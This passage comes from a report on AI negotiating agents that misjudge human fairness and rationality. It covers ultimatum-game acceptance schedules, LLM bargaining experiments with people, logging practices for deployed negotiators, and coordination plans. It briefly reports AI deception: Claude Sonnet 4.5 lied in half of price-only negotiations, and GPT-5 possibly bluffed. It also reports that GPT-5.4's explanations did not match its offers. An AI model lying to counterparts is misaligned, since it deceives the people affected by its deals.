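People differ in how much they mind getting less than the other party, so an agent needs an acceptance schedule, which gives the share of people who accept each size of offer. The schedule below is invented for illustration. The last column compares the combined payoff from each offer with that from an offer of 40.

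| Offer | Accepted | Principal gets | Counterpart gets | Lost surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20% | 18 | 2 | 75 |
| 20 | 50% | 40 | 10 | 45 |
| 30 | 75% | 52.5 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 40 | 95% | 57 | 38 | – |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | −5 |

Solving the threshold formula for α gives the distribution of α that the schedule implies. A fifth of these people have an α of 0.125 or less, half have at most 0.33, three-quarters have at most 0.75, and 5 percent have more than 2.

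The people in this illustration probably don't refuse too readily. Half of them accept 20 and a fifth accept 10, whereas in Güth and Kocher's survey acceptance is approaching zero at offers that low. As a second check, suppose 45 percent of proposers offer 50, 25 percent offer 40, and the rest divide equally between 30 and 20. Their average offer is 40, and on this schedule 12.5 percent of them meet a refusal, compared with 16.2 percent in the pooled experiments. So the illustration, if anything, understates the losses from low offers.

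The best offer in the table is 40, which earns the principal 57 on average. An offer of 10 earns the principal 18, a loss of 39. The counterpart gets 2 instead of 38, a loss of 36. Together they lose 75 in surplus. The published rates suggest that perhaps almost nobody would accept 10. If nobody did, the principal would lose 57 and the counterpart 38.

With a smaller error, such as an offer of 30, the principal loses only 4.5, because better terms on the completed deals nearly make up for the ones that fall through. The counterpart loses 15.5. A firm that looked only at its own results might never notice the problem, and it would have little reason to fix it if it did.

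An agent needs to understand more than the typical person. Half of these people would accept 20, so an agent that knew only this might offer 20 and lose half its deals. Araujo and Uhlig's assumption that everyone accepts 25 percent or more has a similar weakness, because it implies that nobody has an α above 0.5. Under that assumption, an offer of 25 earns 75. On the schedule above, if acceptance at 25 lies halfway between the rows for 20 and 30, the same offer earns 47, 10 less than an offer of 40.

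So far the counterpart's loss is in money, but people who refuse an offer evidently get something out of refusing. Of every 100 people in the example, 75 would refuse 10 but accept 40. Suppose refusing is worth v dollars to each of them, in satisfaction or self-respect. The average loss to counterparts is then

36 − 0.75v

Each of the 75 passed up 10 dollars in order to refuse, so v is at least 10. And it is less than 40, unless they would rather receive an insulting offer than a decent one. The loss therefore lies somewhere between 6 and 28.5. (The five people who refuse both offers are equally well off either way, as long as refusing 10 is no sweeter than refusing 40.)

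In Fehr and Schmidt's model, refusing only spares the person a bad deal and has no value in itself. Someone with an α of 0.5 values an offer of 10 at −30, so they refuse and end at 0. They would have valued an offer of 40 at 30, because they mind being 20 behind. Compared with that offer, they lose 30 by their own valuation and 40 in money. Whether or not refusing has value in itself, the money figure overstates the refuser's loss. The principal still loses 39, because the refuser's pleasure in refusing doesn't benefit the principal.

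### Do language models make such offers?

Some models make low offers, and GPT-5 mini's average offer in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment would fall below the lowest offer in the table. Most of the evidence on other models points to offers much closer to half.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models for an offer 100 times each and compared the answers with human data. The offers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did not differ significantly from people's. A small version of Qwen2.5 offered more than people did. All four models are now fairly old, and two were small for their time.

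A fair offer doesn't show that a model expects people to refuse unfair ones. GPT-4o also gave away exactly half in all 100 runs of the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse, so it may simply favour equal splits. In that case, its offers are very weak evidence of what it expects of people. Its own answers as a responder don't reveal this either. It was willing to accept 1 dollar out of 100 in every run, but if it had assumed that people would do the same, it would have offered next to nothing.

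That 1 dollar is also hard to reconcile with *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), which generalises from the literature that models refuse low offers much as people do unless instructed to act as purely rational maximisers. GPT-4o accepted the offer with no assigned persona.

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave six models a greedy, fair or selfless character and had them bargain with one another over 10 dollars, with up to five rounds to agree. The models included o3-mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, both built to reason before answering. The researchers used the human literature to set a benchmark for greedy proposers of keeping at least 70 percent. The greedy agents almost always chose a strategy that matched their character, but their proposals fell short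 of the benchmark. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences keeps the models from making extreme demands. If so, prompting a model to be greedy moves its offers towards the equilibrium but leaves them well short of it.

Telling an agent to maximise its earnings doesn't necessarily push it towards the equilibrium. Against the schedule above, an offer of 40 earns the most. The instruction leads to an offer of 1 only if the model also expects people to accept 1, as GPT-5 mini apparently did. Reasoning ability doesn't determine the offer either, since the small DeepSeek model that offered close to half also reasons at length. The evidence that stronger reasoning lowers offers comes from only a few models.

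Testing one model against another is a poor substitute for testing it against people. In Yadav and colleagues' games, a greedy proposer and a greedy responder reached a deal 93.7 percent of the time, partly because of the extra rounds. But an agent that practises on responders like GPT-4o, which accepts 1 dollar, will learn that low offers work well.

Fu and colleagues come closer to the test we would want. Their participants faced a GPT-based agent for real money, at 40 yen a point in one randomly chosen round. But a person who refuses an offer in their game can usually make a counter-offer, so they lose less by refusing than they would in a one-shot game. The results therefore can't supply the missing schedule for a single take-it-or-leave-it offer from a current model.

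### When the offer comes from a machine

Nearly all the refusal rates above come from people responding to offers from other people. An agent needs to know how often people refuse offers from an agent, and studies of this have found conflicting results.

Fu and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found a substantial aversion to bargaining with an autonomous AI, and many responders would pay to face a human instead. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found that people treated human and algorithmic opponents much alike in a one-shot game. When Borthakur and colleagues (2025) had people play repeatedly, participants refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person, but refused favourable ones less often. In Fu and colleagues' own experiment, people were about equally willing to accept an unfair offer from a human and from an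 AI whose earnings went to nobody.

Some of this conflict may be only apparent. A person can dislike facing a machine, and even pay to avoid it, yet still accept its offer. Repetition may also explain some of the conflict. Unlike someone who plays once, a person who will meet the same opponent again can refuse an offer to get a better one next time, and may think a machine is especially easy to train. But repetition would not explain why Borthakur and colleagues' participants were more willing to accept a machine's generosity.

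Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,505 American adults how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible split of a sum, in steps of 10 percent, with a bonus for matching the most common answer. People rated refusals as more appropriate overall when the proposer was a language model acting for a person. The whole difference came from offers of 60 percent or more, for which ratings were 0.12 to 0.17 higher on a scale from −1 to 1. Ratings for offers of half or less did not differ significantly.

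This is nearly the reverse of what Borthakur and colleagues observed. One study found that people were harsher towards low offers from a machine than from a person, and more lenient towards high ones. The other found that people judged low offers from both the same way, but thought it more acceptable to refuse a high offer from a machine. The findings may be compatible, because the first study recorded choices and the second recorded opinions about what others would approve of. People may think it socially acceptable to refuse a machine's generous offer even when refusing it would be foolish.

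Niszczota and Antoniou also asked a British sample about the dictator game, in which the recipient can't refuse the offer. There, however, people judged a low offer from a language model more harshly than the same offer from a person. The gap was widest, at 0.21, when the recipient got 40 percent. Perhaps a low offer offends people less when they can refuse it.

Whether people refuse a low offer from an AI may also depend on who gets the AI's earnings. Fu and colleagues found that responders became more willing to accept an AI's unfair offers when its earnings might go to another participant, as if they were reluctant to deprive that person. Fehr and Schmidt's model would lead us to expect the opposite, because inequality-averse people compare their payoff with somebody else's, and they have more reason to envy a person than a machine. Ozkes and colleagues found that people were more willing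 to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a person. A player can give up money by offering more or by refusing more offers, but Fu and colleagues' participants did not offer significantly more, and they refused less. Both teams conclude that a human beneficiary matters, but they seem to disagree about the effect.

For an agent choosing an offer, the dispute matters less than it might seem. On the illustrative schedule, an offer of 40 earns more than an equal split as long as at least five people in six accept it. If hostility to machines pushed acceptance below that level, the agent should offer 50, earning its principal 7 less than the 57 it could have earned from a friendlier public. If people were instead lenient toward machines, more than 63 percent of them, rather than 20 percent, would have to accept an offer of 10 for it to earn 57, and none of these studies suggests a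 shift close to that size.

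## Measuring delay and impasse in longer negotiations

In most negotiations, unlike in the ultimatum game, a person who refuses an offer can make a counteroffer. An agent that asks for too much may therefore delay the deal rather than lose it, and a count of completed deals won't include the harm from that delay.

The three-stage game that Fu and colleagues used is small enough to solve by hand. Player 1 makes the offers in stages 1 and 3, and Player 2 makes the offer in stage 2. Player 1's discount for each stage of delay is 0.6, which is milder than Player 2's 0.4.

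Suppose both players care only about points and reason perfectly. In stage 3, player 1 can offer nothing and keep all 100 points, which are worth 36 after two stages of delay. In stage 2, player 2 must offer 60, because 60 × 0.6 = 36, and keeps 40, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. So in stage 1, player 1 offers 16, and player 2 accepts at once.

An agent that opens with an offer of 16 assumes that a person would accept nothing at all in stage 3, and the ultimatum experiments suggest that this assumption is wrong. Suppose instead that both players expect stage 3 to end in a split of 60 to 40, as an ultimatum game might. Player 1's 60 points would then be worth 21.6, so player 2 needs to offer only 36 in stage 2 and can keep 64, worth 25.6. Even a player 2 who cares only about points should therefore refuse an opening offer of 16.

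If player 2 refuses the 16 points and the two split equally in stage 2, they receive 30 and 20. Player 2 gains 4 points by refusing. Player 1 gets 30 points instead of the 84 it asked for, and half the surplus is lost.

### People against GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues ran this game in March 2026 with 78 people at the University of Osaka, most of them undergraduates, divided into three groups of 26. In one group, people played each other. In another, they played an agent based on GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. The third group also played the agent, but each participant had an even chance of being paid based on what an agent in the same role had earned against somebody else. The points a person left to the agent could therefore end up as another participant's pay. The instructions did not state this, so people had to infer it from the rule for their own pay.

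Everyone played ten games, with a randomly chosen role each time. The agent received the rules and the history of the current game but no advice on strategy.

The agent opened with 40 in 253 of its 260 games as player 1, and with the textbook offer of 16 only once. Player 2 would find it hard to do better by refusing 40, because even all 100 points in stage 2 would be worth only 40 to them. But the agent may not have chosen 40 for that reason. In separate runs, Fu and colleagues asked it to explain its opening offer. One explanation was that player 2 should accept anything from 17 up, since even 100 points in stage 3 would be worth only 16 to them. The agent then offered 40 to make acceptance attractive. This explanation leaves out stage 2, where player 2 makes the offer and might do much better than 17.

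Asking for an explanation also seems to have changed the offers. The agent offered 16 in 26 of the 260 separate runs, compared with 1 of the 260 real games. If a firm tests its agent without asking for explanations and later requires them, the agent may make different offers than it did in testing.

When the agent's points went to nobody, people accepted 86.0 percent of its opening offers below 50, about the same as from other people (85.3 percent). When another person might benefit, they accepted 97.6 percent. Participants in that group had their own points counted towards their pay only half the time, so refusing cost them less on average, but they refused only 3 of 130 opening offers. If they accepted more because they cared about the other participant, an experiment in which the agent's points go to nobody may overstate how often people will refuse an agent acting for a real person or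 company. However, people may care less about Walmart's earnings than about a fellow student's.

People who refused the agent's offer of 40 nearly always gave up points by refusing. On average, their counteroffers gave the agent 19 points and kept 81 for themselves, but those 81 would have been worth only about 32 even if the agent had accepted. People gave up points in all 18 refusals in the group whose agent earned for nobody, compared with 11 of the 15 refusals between people. Anyone who refuses 40 and then makes a counteroffer above zero is bound to lose points, so this difference doesn't show that people are more willing to give up points to punish a machine.

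The experiment may also have made participants more willing to accept offers. Before they could play, they had to answer a question about how good a counteroffer would need to be to justify refusing 20 points. Suppliers aren't normally asked such a question before they negotiate.

The table shows when the games ended. The lost surplus is an estimate that treats every deal in stages 2 and 3 as an equal split.

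| | Two people | Person and agent | Person and agent, another person may benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 130 | 260 | 260 |
| Deal in stage 1 | 115 | 222 | 236 |
| Deal in stage 2 | 1 | 24 | 21 |
| Deal in stage 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| No deal | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Lost surplus per game | 10.6 | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| Average for people as player 1 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average for people as player 2 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

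Fu and colleagues compared the average stage at which games ended, counting a game without a deal as stage 4. They found no significant difference between games with two people and games with an agent that earned for nobody. When another person might benefit, deals came significantly earlier. But this measure counts an impasse as only one stage worse than a deal in stage 3, even though an impasse destroys everything that was left. In the games between two people, the 11 that ended without a deal account for about 8.5 of the 10.6 points lost per game. In the games with an agent that earned for nobody, most of the loss came from delay.

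The agent caused much of that delay. It refused 20 of the 130 opening offers people made to it, while people refused 18 of its opening offers. In the group where another person might benefit, it refused 21 and people refused 3. In further tests, the agent refused offers of 30 points 38 percent of the time. After a refusal, it usually offered player 1 60 points and kept 40, which were worth 16 after the delay. That is the textbook counteroffer, but a player who intends to make it should accept anything above 16. If the person accepts the 60, the agent gets 16 instead of 30 and the person gets 36 instead of 70, a much larger loss. The cause is the agent's poor planning rather than a wrong view of the person.

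Even so, people did slightly better against the agent than against each other. Averaged over both roles, they earned 44.7 points a game against other people, 46.5 against an agent whose earnings went to nobody, and 47.9 against one whose earnings might go to another person. As player 1, they earned more against the agent than against people, partly because they offered it less (38.2 versus 41.7). As player 2, they earned 1.3 points less against the agent whose earnings went to nobody than against people, but this difference is not significant after controlling for personal characteristics.

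We can use these results to estimate the losses if an agent did open with 16. We assume that 86 percent of people accept 40, that 10 percent accept 16, which is a guess, and that every refusal leads to an equal split in stage 2. On average, opening with 40 earns the principal 55.8 points and the person 37.2, while opening with 16 earns them 35.4 and 19.6. The lower offer therefore loses the principal 20.4 points and the person 17.6. For the principal to break even, 48 percent of people would have to accept 16.

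A trial with new counterparts can also give a misleading refusal rate. People's opening offers fell by almost a point with each game, and in the later games nearly everyone who faced the agent accepted offers below half. So the same agent would show a higher refusal rate after three games than after ten.

### Agents that assume any gain is enough

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* studied a game in which players don't know how much the others value what they are trading, unlike in Fu and colleagues' game, where both players know what a point is worth to the other. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, drawn from a range of 10 cents to 1 dollar. Each player proposes three swaps. If both of the other players accept a swap, one of them is chosen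 at random to make it. A player who values blue chips at 90 cents can buy them with green chips from a player who values them at 20 cents, and both gain.

The Bayesian agents in this game were built to assume that other players accept any trade that leaves them even slightly better off. Each agent assigns a probability to each value the others might have and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. When another player refuses a trade, the agent rules out every value at which that player would have gained from it.

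With three colours of chip, groups of people reached 59 percent of the possible surplus, groups of GPT-4o agents reached 62 percent and groups of Bayesian agents reached 80 percent. The difference between people and GPT-4o could easily be chance, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 42 percent. (The possible surplus is what a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve, so no group was likely to reach 100.)

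The experiment did not measure what people would lose by negotiating with the Bayesian agents, because people played only with people and each kind of agent played only with its own kind. The Bayesian agents assumed that others would accept any gain, which was true of every agent they played. They often refused one another's proposals, but only because the proposers didn't know their values, never because a profitable trade seemed unfair. Their high score therefore doesn't show that the same assumption would work well with people.

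The trades suggest that people would refuse more often. In completed trades, the proposer gained $1.21 on average in the human groups and $3.17 in the Bayesian groups. The proposals that failed in the human groups would have earned their proposers $1.83 on average, well below the Bayesian agents' average gain. Some of those proposals would have left the other player worse off, so fairness can't explain all the refusals.

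A person who refuses a trade because it seems unfair would also mislead a Bayesian agent. Suppose a person values blue chips at 20 cents, and the agent offers 3 green chips for 5 blue ones. The person would gain 50 cents but dislikes the uneven swap and refuses. Because the trade would have been profitable at any value below 30 cents, the agent concludes that blue chips are worth at least that much to this person and permanently rules out the true value.

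In this case the agent will partly correct the mistake by offering more for blue chips next time, though it has used up one of its three proposals. A person who chooses inconsistently is harder for it to handle. If the same person later accepts 1 green chip for 2 blue ones, which is profitable only if a blue chip is worth less than 25 cents, the agent will have ruled out every possible value on its list.

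The GPT-4o agents, by contrast, made generous offers. In completed trades they gave about 1.8 chips for each chip they received, and they gained only 44 cents as proposers. Other GPT-4o agents accepted these offers, and people probably would too, at the expense of the agent's principal.

### Misjudged people, rigid offers or greater skill

A person can do badly against an agent that hasn't misjudged them. The agent may be the better negotiator, or it may keep to a fixed position no matter who is on the other side.

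Greater skill best explains why GPT-5 gained more than business students in a property sale in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The students, recruited at the end of a negotiation course, bargained with the model in free-form messages. The researchers measured each side's gain over what it would get by walking away. When students sold the property to GPT-5, they captured 39.7 percent of the joint gain. In a job negotiation with several terms to settle, they captured 53.8 percent, but the difference between the two sides could be chance.

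In the property sale, 92.1 percent of the 89 sessions ended in a deal, so students did not generally refuse GPT-5's demands. GPT-5 mostly took a larger share of the deals that went through. Some of its advantage may come from always being the buyer, and some from bluffing, which is hard to check when price is the only issue. In contests between models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 50 percent of price-only negotiations and 23 percent of those with several issues. Lying seems to have helped little, though. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a model that always lied, facing one that never did, would capture only about 3 percentage points more.

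The shares also leave out failed sessions, because there is no gain to divide without a deal. If we count those sessions as zero, students received roughly 36.6 percent of the available gain, GPT-5 received 55.5 percent and 7.9 percent was lost. We can't tell whether GPT-5 caused the failures without knowing how often two students would fail to agree on the same sale.

The best evidence of rigidity comes from models that played only against copies of themselves. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In earlier records of people playing the same game, the median price was $230,000. As buyers, all four models typically opened at $225,000, and two of them usually settled there too. Giving one side more bargaining power often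 had little effect on the models' opening offers.

In the tests that varied bargaining power, the prompt gave the buyer a target price of $225,000. The models may have opened at exactly the seller's minimum because they used that number, not because they expected the seller to accept a deal that gave them almost nothing. No person negotiated with these models, so the tests did not produce a poor outcome for anyone.

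Shah and colleagues use "rigidity" to mean the share of the negotiation that falls outside the main burst of concessions, which they calculate by fitting an S-shaped curve to each side's offers. Human buyers scored 0.64, so their main concessions took up about a third of the negotiation. The model buyers scored between 0.01 and 0.39. By this measure, the people were more rigid than the models, which started from a fixed point but conceded more steadily.

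Knowing what the other side values doesn't necessarily make a model more flexible. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave models this information. The models used it accurately in their reasoning, but it did not reliably improve their results, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

Opening offers matter less in some other negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied 9,840 supply negotiations between models. When the seller opened, the correlation between the opening offer and the final payment was only 0.38. The models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, but a firm can infer little from that rate about how often human suppliers would walk away.

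Fu and colleagues summarise an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers bargained with language-model suppliers over wholesale price and quantity. In most conditions, the results resembled those between people. But when retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the models secured higher prices and a larger share of the surplus.

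The supplier gained what the retailers lost in that condition, which doesn't suggest that the models had overestimated the retailers. A skilled supplier could have exploited the retailers' difficulty in pricing the risk, but a rigid one could have got the same result by holding its price when retailers had no way to argue. It's unclear from the summary which happened. A researcher could distinguish the two by checking whether the supplier changed its offers when the retailer's position changed.

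### What to log in a deployed negotiator

A firm can tell these explanations apart in its own negotiations if it records more than the final prices. The table lists the minimum records it needs.

| | What to record | What to calculate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | Every offer, who refused it, and the agent's forecast of the chance of acceptance | Acceptance rate for each size of offer and each stage, compared with the forecast |
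| Delay | The time and number of offers before a deal | The fall in the deal's value to each side while they negotiated |
| Walkouts | Who left, and each side's last offer | The share of negotiations that failed although the last offer from the counterpart beat the firm's best alternative |
| Each side's gain | The value of the deal and of each side's best alternative | The average gain over all negotiations, with a walkout counted as zero |

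Some walkouts are correct because no price would suit both sides. The calculation in the table counts only the failures that the firm could have avoided by accepting the offer in front of it. It misses cases where both sides would have accepted a price that neither proposed, so it gives a lower limit on avoidable failures. Walkouts are easy to overlook on small purchases, and Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, report that procurement professionals are using the first AI negotiation tools for non-critical items.

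The counterpart's gain is the hardest to measure because suppliers have good reason to hide their alternatives. After the negotiations end, the firm could ask an independent researcher to survey a sample of suppliers, including those who walked away, since they are the most likely to have lost from a bad offer.

The agent's forecasts help distinguish misjudging people from taking a deliberate risk. Suppose an agent makes 100 offers and only 55 people accept. If it forecast 90 acceptances, it misjudged them. If it forecast 55 and made the offers anyway, it understood the risk, and the question is whether the better terms were worth the lost deals. An agent is rigid if its opening offers stay the same while its forecasts change. If its forecasts are accurate, few negotiations fail, and it still takes most of the gain, then greater skill is the more likely explanation. As in the earlier tests,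 the firm should collect forecasts and offers in separate runs on the same negotiation history.

These figures should also be compared with those for people negotiating similar purchases. When GPT-5.4's points went to nobody, about 2 percent of the games against it ended without a deal. When two people played each other, they failed to agree more than four times as often. Without that comparison, the 2 percent could look like a drawback of using the agent.

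## Checking plans that need people to play their part

A joint plan can fail even though nobody refuses it. An agent might organise ten workshops to fill one large order, tell each what to make, hear no objections, and find on delivery day that only nine parts have arrived. To choose between such plans, the agent has to forecast what people will do. An agent that expects too much rationality may forecast that they will all play their part in an equilibrium, since nobody gains by doing otherwise if everyone else follows the plan.

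### Why an equilibrium is an unsafe forecast

A game may have several equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters separately choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a version in which each hunter gets 4 points if both choose the stag and 2 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose the stag gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both choosing the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the hare.

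An agent might expect rational hunters to pick the equilibrium that pays more. But suppose a hunter thinks the other will choose the stag with probability p. Going after the stag is then worth 4p, and going after the hare is worth

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

so the stag is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either should take the hare. This hunter reasons perfectly and wants only points, but doesn't trust the other enough. In a riskier version of the game, the hare pays 3 if both choose it and 4 if only one does, the stag pays 5, and the threshold rises to three-quarters.

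People may also fail to find an equilibrium at all. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the person who gets their favourite earns 10, the other earns 7, and both earn nothing if they go to different places. Meeting at either event is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each person goes to their own favourite with probability 10/17, so they meet only 48 percent of the time and earn about 4.1 each on average. So even an agent that knew the couple would play an equilibrium couldn't tell whether their combined payoff would average 17 or about 8.

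Real behaviour can also fall between the equilibria. Zheng and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 65 each, two defectors get 35 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 100 and leaves the other with 10. Suppose each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, so that three more follow on average. If both players cooperate until the other defects, a player who defects gains 35 now but loses 30 in every later round, or 90 in total on average. Steady cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, and so can steady defection. In the human experiment that Zheng and colleagues used as their benchmark, people facing the same chance of another round cooperated 38 percent of the time. Perhaps some pairs had settled on cooperation and others on defection, but an agent about to meet one of these people would still need to base its plan on the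 38 percent rate.

### What a plan is worth at the real rate

To check a plan, the agent or its supervisor should list what each person has to do, estimate how often people in that position do it, and calculate what the plan is worth at those rates.

Suppose each of the ten workshops spends $5,000 on materials and receives $15,000 if all ten deliver on time. If any workshop fails to do so, the customer cancels the order and pays nobody. A workshop that drops out spends nothing. Alternatively, the agent could find each workshop a separate small job worth a guaranteed $6,000. An agent that assumes every workshop will deliver on time expects the large order to leave each with $10,000, so it chooses the large order.

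Now suppose that workshops deliver on time 95 percent of the time, independently of one another. All ten then deliver with probability

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A workshop that does its own part still depends on the other nine, so on average it nets

15 × 0.95^9 − 5 ≈ 4.5

which is less than half of what the agent expected, and less than the small job would have paid. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. For comparison, the ten small jobs would be worth 60 in total.

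| Each workshop delivers | All ten deliver | Average for a workshop that delivers | Average total for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 100 |
| 99% | 90% | 8.7 | 86 |
| 97% | 74% | 6.4 | 62 |
| 95% | 60% | 4.5 | 42 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.8 | 7 |

At 95 percent, choosing the large order loses a surplus of about 18. When the order fails, every workshop that delivered loses 5, which leaves it 11 worse off than a small job would have. A workshop that dropped out ends with 0, so the people who did what the agent expected lose more than those who didn't.

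For a reliable workshop, the large order beats the small jobs only if the others each deliver at least 96.6 percent of the time, and it takes a lot of data to tell that rate from 95 percent. If a workshop has delivered on time in 19 of its last 20 orders, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 99.9 percent. An order that needs ten such workshops could be almost sure to fail or almost sure to succeed. The number of steps each person has to complete also matters. If someone must read a message, buy the right material and book a van, and does each of these 98 percent of the time, they do all three only 94 percent of the time.

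The formula gives too low a chance of success if people tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where the only cause of failure is a storm that stops every workshop, the order succeeds 95 percent of the time.

Changing the plan is often easier than changing the people. If the customer would accept any nine of the ten parts, the order would succeed 91 percent of the time, and a workshop that delivered would net 8.9 on average. Allowing for one failure is therefore worth slightly more to that workshop than raising everyone's compliance to 99 percent.

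The rate may also depend on what people know. If the owners can take the small jobs on their own, the large order becomes a stag hunt with ten hunters. An owner who hears that the others deliver 95 percent of the time should take the small job, which pushes compliance below 95 percent and gives the remaining owners more reason to leave. A rate from past orders, when no small jobs were on offer, would then be too high. The agent shouldn't hide the odds to keep people in, because those who stay would lose the 5.

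### A partner who takes turns

When people play the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly, they often take turns, meeting at the football one evening and at the ballet the next. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds with a simple program that alternates this way, starting with GPT-4's preferred option. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so the two matched only half the time.

Taking turns would have earned each player 85 points. Instead, GPT-4 earned 50 and its partner 35. Together they missed out on half the points they could have earned, and the partner lost more than GPT-4 did.

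GPT-4 could in principle be overestimating its partner's rationality. Against someone who will never budge, a player who cares only about points should give in, because 7 is better than nothing. If GPT-4 expected its partner to work this out, it would make sense to hold firm and earn 10 a round.

But the experiment gives good evidence against this explanation. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it got the alternating pattern right from round 5, or from round 3 when they showed it the same game as an outside observer. So by the middle of the game it could tell that its partner wasn't giving in. When they asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought, it began to alternate in round 5, as soon as its predictions were correct.

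GPT-4's failure was therefore in adapting to its partner. It may have made a correct forecast and not used it, but it may equally have made no forecast until asked, because it had to answer with a single token (roughly a word) and had no room to reason. The first four rounds are harder to judge because its predictions were not yet reliable.

The same paper has a result that looks more like an overestimate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. When the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again, as if it had taken the single defection for a deliberate choice. But when they told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. Defecting earned the most points against such a partner,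 so a wrong forecast can't have been the only reason GPT-4 didn't cooperate. Other models are less harsh. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as people typically do.

Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 people to play ten rounds of each game, with points worth a cent each. Participants knew they might face a person or a machine, but all of them played GPT-4. About half played the ordinary version, and the rest played the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played the predicting version matched with it more often and scored significantly more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was somewhat more common with the predicting version, but people's scores were about the same. People were also more likely to mistake the predicting version for a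 human.

This experiment measures what people gained from the extra prompt. No one was paired with another person, so we can't tell how much people lost by having GPT-4 as a partner.

*FAIRGAME* (2025) had later models play repeated rounds of the Battle of the Sexes with assigned personalities. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated. These games had no human players, and two agents can coordinate perfectly if one always gives in, so even Claude's score doesn't show that it would take turns with a person. These models are now old, and newer ones that reason before answering may well predict their partner without being told to. A developer can check whether an agent does this by running the alternating program against it, which takes only ten rounds.

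### The robot that reached for the wrong cup

Unlike GPT-4, which failed to use a forecast it could make, a robot arm in an older experiment acted on its forecast, but the forecast was wrong. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) had people and the robot stack five cups into a tower together. The person could aim for a stable tower, which never fell and earned 20 points, or for one that took less effort to build and earned 105 points if it stood, but collapsed 80 percent of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, so the robot wrongly expected people to build it and reached for the cup that tower would need.

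People built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. The robot then often went for the cup the person wanted and had to replan its movement. One participant complained that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

The robot's model did allow for mistakes, using the quantal response rule described earlier, which Kwon and colleagues call "noisily rational". But no amount of noise can make that rule predict that most people will prefer the stable tower, because the robot was wrong about what people wanted. Even people who choose completely at random build the stable tower only half the time. Someone who dislikes risk may value points at, say, their square root. A sure 20 is then worth about 4.5 to them and a 20 percent chance of 105 is worth about 2, so the stable tower is clearly better for them.

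Kwon and colleagues compared this robot with one whose model of people included their attitudes to risk. With the risk-aware robot, people finished the tower in significantly less time. The robot's arm also travelled a significantly shorter distance, which they took as a sign that it got in people's way less. People felt they had worked more efficiently with the risk-aware robot, though their preference for it was not quite statistically significant.

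The test had ten participants, all from Stanford University, and six had worked with the robot before. After ten practice trials, each person built one recorded tower with each version of the robot. The direction of the effect is believable, since a robot that grabs your cup is bound to slow you down, but ten people are too few to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. The preference for the stable tower has better support, because most of the 50 people in a separate online survey also chose it.

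Another of their surveys helps to show when an agent should worry about this error. Thirty people imagined driving towards a yellow light, with a fine for running a red light and a different fine for returning a rental car late. When the light had only a 5 percent chance of turning red, accelerating was the better bet, but most people said they would stop. When one option was much better than the other, they chose it 93 percent of the time. So the less people have to lose by choosing badly, the riskier it is for an agent to assume that they will choose well. Even when the options are nearly equal for the person, as the towers were, the choice can matter a good deal to the plan.

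Overestimating these drivers' rationality would mostly waste time. An automated car waiting to turn left across their path would expect them to speed up, so it would wait for them even though they then stopped. The dangerous error is expecting a driver to stop when they in fact accelerate. Kwon and colleagues simulated drivers who ran lights that usually turned red, and found that the noisily rational model predicted them poorly too.

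The researchers had to build the assumption that people are rational into their robot by hand. The language models that Liu and colleagues tested made a similar assumption unprompted, so an agent that plans with such a model could repeat the robot's mistake even if no one chose to build the assumption in.

### Cars that expect others to give way

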